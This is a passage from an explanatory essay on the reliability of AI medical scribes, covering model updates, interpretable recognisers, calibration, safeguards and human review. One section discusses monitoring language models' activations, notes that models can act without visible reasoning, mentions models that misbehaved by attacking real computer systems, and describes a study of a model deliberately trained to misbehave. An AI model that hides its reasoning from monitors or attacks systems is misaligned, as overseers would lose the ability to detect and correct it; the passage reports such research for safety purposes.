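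The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, whereas a company can replace the network behind a scribe overnight. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three products. OpenAI's update to Whisper in 2023 removed most of the hallucinations that researchers had found a few months earlier, but another update could introduce new ones. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital managers, advises them to secure a contractual right to check performance when vendors update their models.

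None of this refutes London. He calls for thorough testing in the setting where people will use the system, as regulators do for new drugs. Neither Ontario's two recordings nor the MHRA's exemption comes close to that standard.

### Could doctors use a recogniser they understand?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use understandable ones from the start. Her main reasons were that an explanation produced after the fact can misrepresent what the model did, and that an understandable model is often just as accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as a secret commercial formula used in American courts.

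The disagreement between explanations of near-identical speech networks gives some support to her first reason.

Her second reason is harder to apply to speech recognition, because it works best when each input already means something, as a person's age does. A single pressure measurement from a recording means nothing alone, so a person or a program has to turn the measurements into useful features. Recognisers with hand-designed features made many more errors than even the early deep networks, and the best later systems built from separate parts also used deep networks to process the sound. No known recogniser is both fully understandable and as accurate as the best opaque ones.

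Replacing a modern scribe with an understandable recogniser would therefore mean accepting more errors, and explaining why the wrong drug was in a patient's notes would hardly make the patient safer. Having doctors write the notes themselves is a more realistic alternative, and Rudin's argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the opaque system is better.

Part of her advice is still practical, because the checks around a recogniser can be simple enough for anyone to understand, even if the recogniser isn't. A scribe could compare every drug in its note with the transcript and the patient's list of medicines, and mark any that appear in neither. This check would flag the Prozac entry if neither source mentioned Prozac. It would miss "null demyelination", which isn't a drug, and any wrong drug the recogniser had written into the transcript.

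### Watching the network while it works

Partial understanding might be enough if engineers could use it to warn people about a particular mistake. They would build monitors that read the network's activations during use and raise an alarm, without having to explain the whole network. A monitor examines every new consultation, including those unlike anything in the test set.

Developers of language models have recently moved towards this goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, changed its priorities. The team used to aim to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by splitting it into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that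 newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what led to an action. Another is that investigators need to find out what caused models' misbehaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems.

The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely and has had more success with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its products, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change a year earlier at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems.

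One of Anthropic's methods for translating activations into text shows why caution is sensible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models trained together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a description could help the second model and still mislead a human reader. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training and helped automated investigators examine a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers also checked their main findings with other methods.

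These tests involved Anthropic's Claude models. The part of a scribe that writes the summary is also a language model, so similar tools might work there. The nearest equivalents for speech recognisers are probes that detect hallucinations, and one of these probes missed half of the hallucinations in the strictest test.

Even an imperfect monitor can help if it catches errors that doctors miss. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of errors and a monitor catches 50%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get past both. If the monitor catches only errors that the doctor would have caught anyway, 20% still get through. An incorrect sentence that is fluent and medically plausible might well get past both, and only a test of the two together would show how much a monitor adds.

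### What each safeguard catches

Hospitals don't have to wait for better monitors. Several ordinary safeguards exist, and they catch different errors:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Words that sounded ambiguous to the recogniser | Dropped words, fluent inventions, errors in the summary |
| Stored audio | Any disputed claim about what someone said | Errors that nobody suspects |
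| Tests by group and setting | High error rates for an accent, a speech disorder or a type of clinic | The error in today's note |
| Human review | Anything the reviewer remembers or can look up | Plausible errors, omissions, errors on a busy day |

A confidence score is the probability that the recogniser gave to a word. It is useful only if the recogniser is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort words into groups with similar scores and compute

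calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N words. Suppose 800 words have an average score of 0.98, and 97% of them are right, while 200 words have an average score of 0.70, and only 55% are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.038. Most of it comes from the uncertain words, which are the ones a doctor would want to check.

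Engineers can often reduce such overconfidence by dividing the network's final scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If "fifteen" has a score of 4 and "fifty" a score of 1, with no other candidates, the recogniser gives "fifteen" a probability of 95%. With T = 2 this falls to 82%, which might be low enough for the software to highlight the dose. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the transcript doesn't change. But engineers choose T using a particular set of recordings, and a value that suits quiet consulting rooms may leave the recogniser overconfident in a noisy ward.

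Good calibration wouldn't solve the worst problems. A stock phrase that the recogniser invents can get high scores, because each word makes the next more probable. When the recogniser drops "null", there is no word left to score, although the next word's score might fall. The recogniser's scores also don't reflect changes that the summariser makes afterwards.

People who disagree about any of these errors can check the stored audio. If they also have the transcript, they could tell whether the recogniser or the summariser introduced the error. But someone has to suspect an error first, and recordings of medical consultations are sensitive. In Healthwatch England's poll, only 23% of people said they would be comfortable with a scribe in the room while they discussed domestic abuse.

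Testing each group of speakers and each setting separately can show differences that average scores hide. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they control bias but not to prove that their methods work. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI scribe fails in fewer than 1% of consultations takes about 300 consultations without a failure, so a buyer who wants that assurance for each of ten accents needs about 3,000. A looser standard would need fewer recordings, but two recordings are too few to support a claim about any group.

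All of these arrangements leave the final check to a person. In its letter, NHS England makes users responsible for approving whatever a scribe produces, and asks hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* describes a 2025 case in which review failed in another way. A healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record described chest pain and type 2 diabetes, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road". The tool summarised documents rather than speech. According to the NHS, a member of staff noticed problems in the draft, but got distracted and saved the original version by mistake. Fortune (2025) reports that the tool was registered as a medical device in the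 lowest risk class, and that a clinician should have reviewed its output before it entered the record. Despite these safeguards, a nurse found the error only after the invitation had gone out.

Reviewers may also not remember enough to check a note. A review of 27 articles, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, mentions clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recall something that isn't on the page. Software can do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that had access to patients' records and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries, but it didn't check for omissions.

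Patients remember their own consultations, and Healthwatch England's stories suggest that they would catch some errors if they could read their notes. This wouldn't work equally well for everyone. The patient who spotted the false diagnosis had medical training. Another patient, who has a communication disability, told Healthwatch England that the notes didn't match what they had meant to say and that family doctors were unwilling to adapt to their needs.

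Careful review also uses up the time that scribes save. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the scribe makes errors in 31.3% of its notes, the rate given in *One note in three*. About six notes a day need correcting. A doctor who corrects nine out of ten of them still signs about three faulty notes in a five-day week. If checking each note takes two minutes, most or all of the reported time saving is lost.
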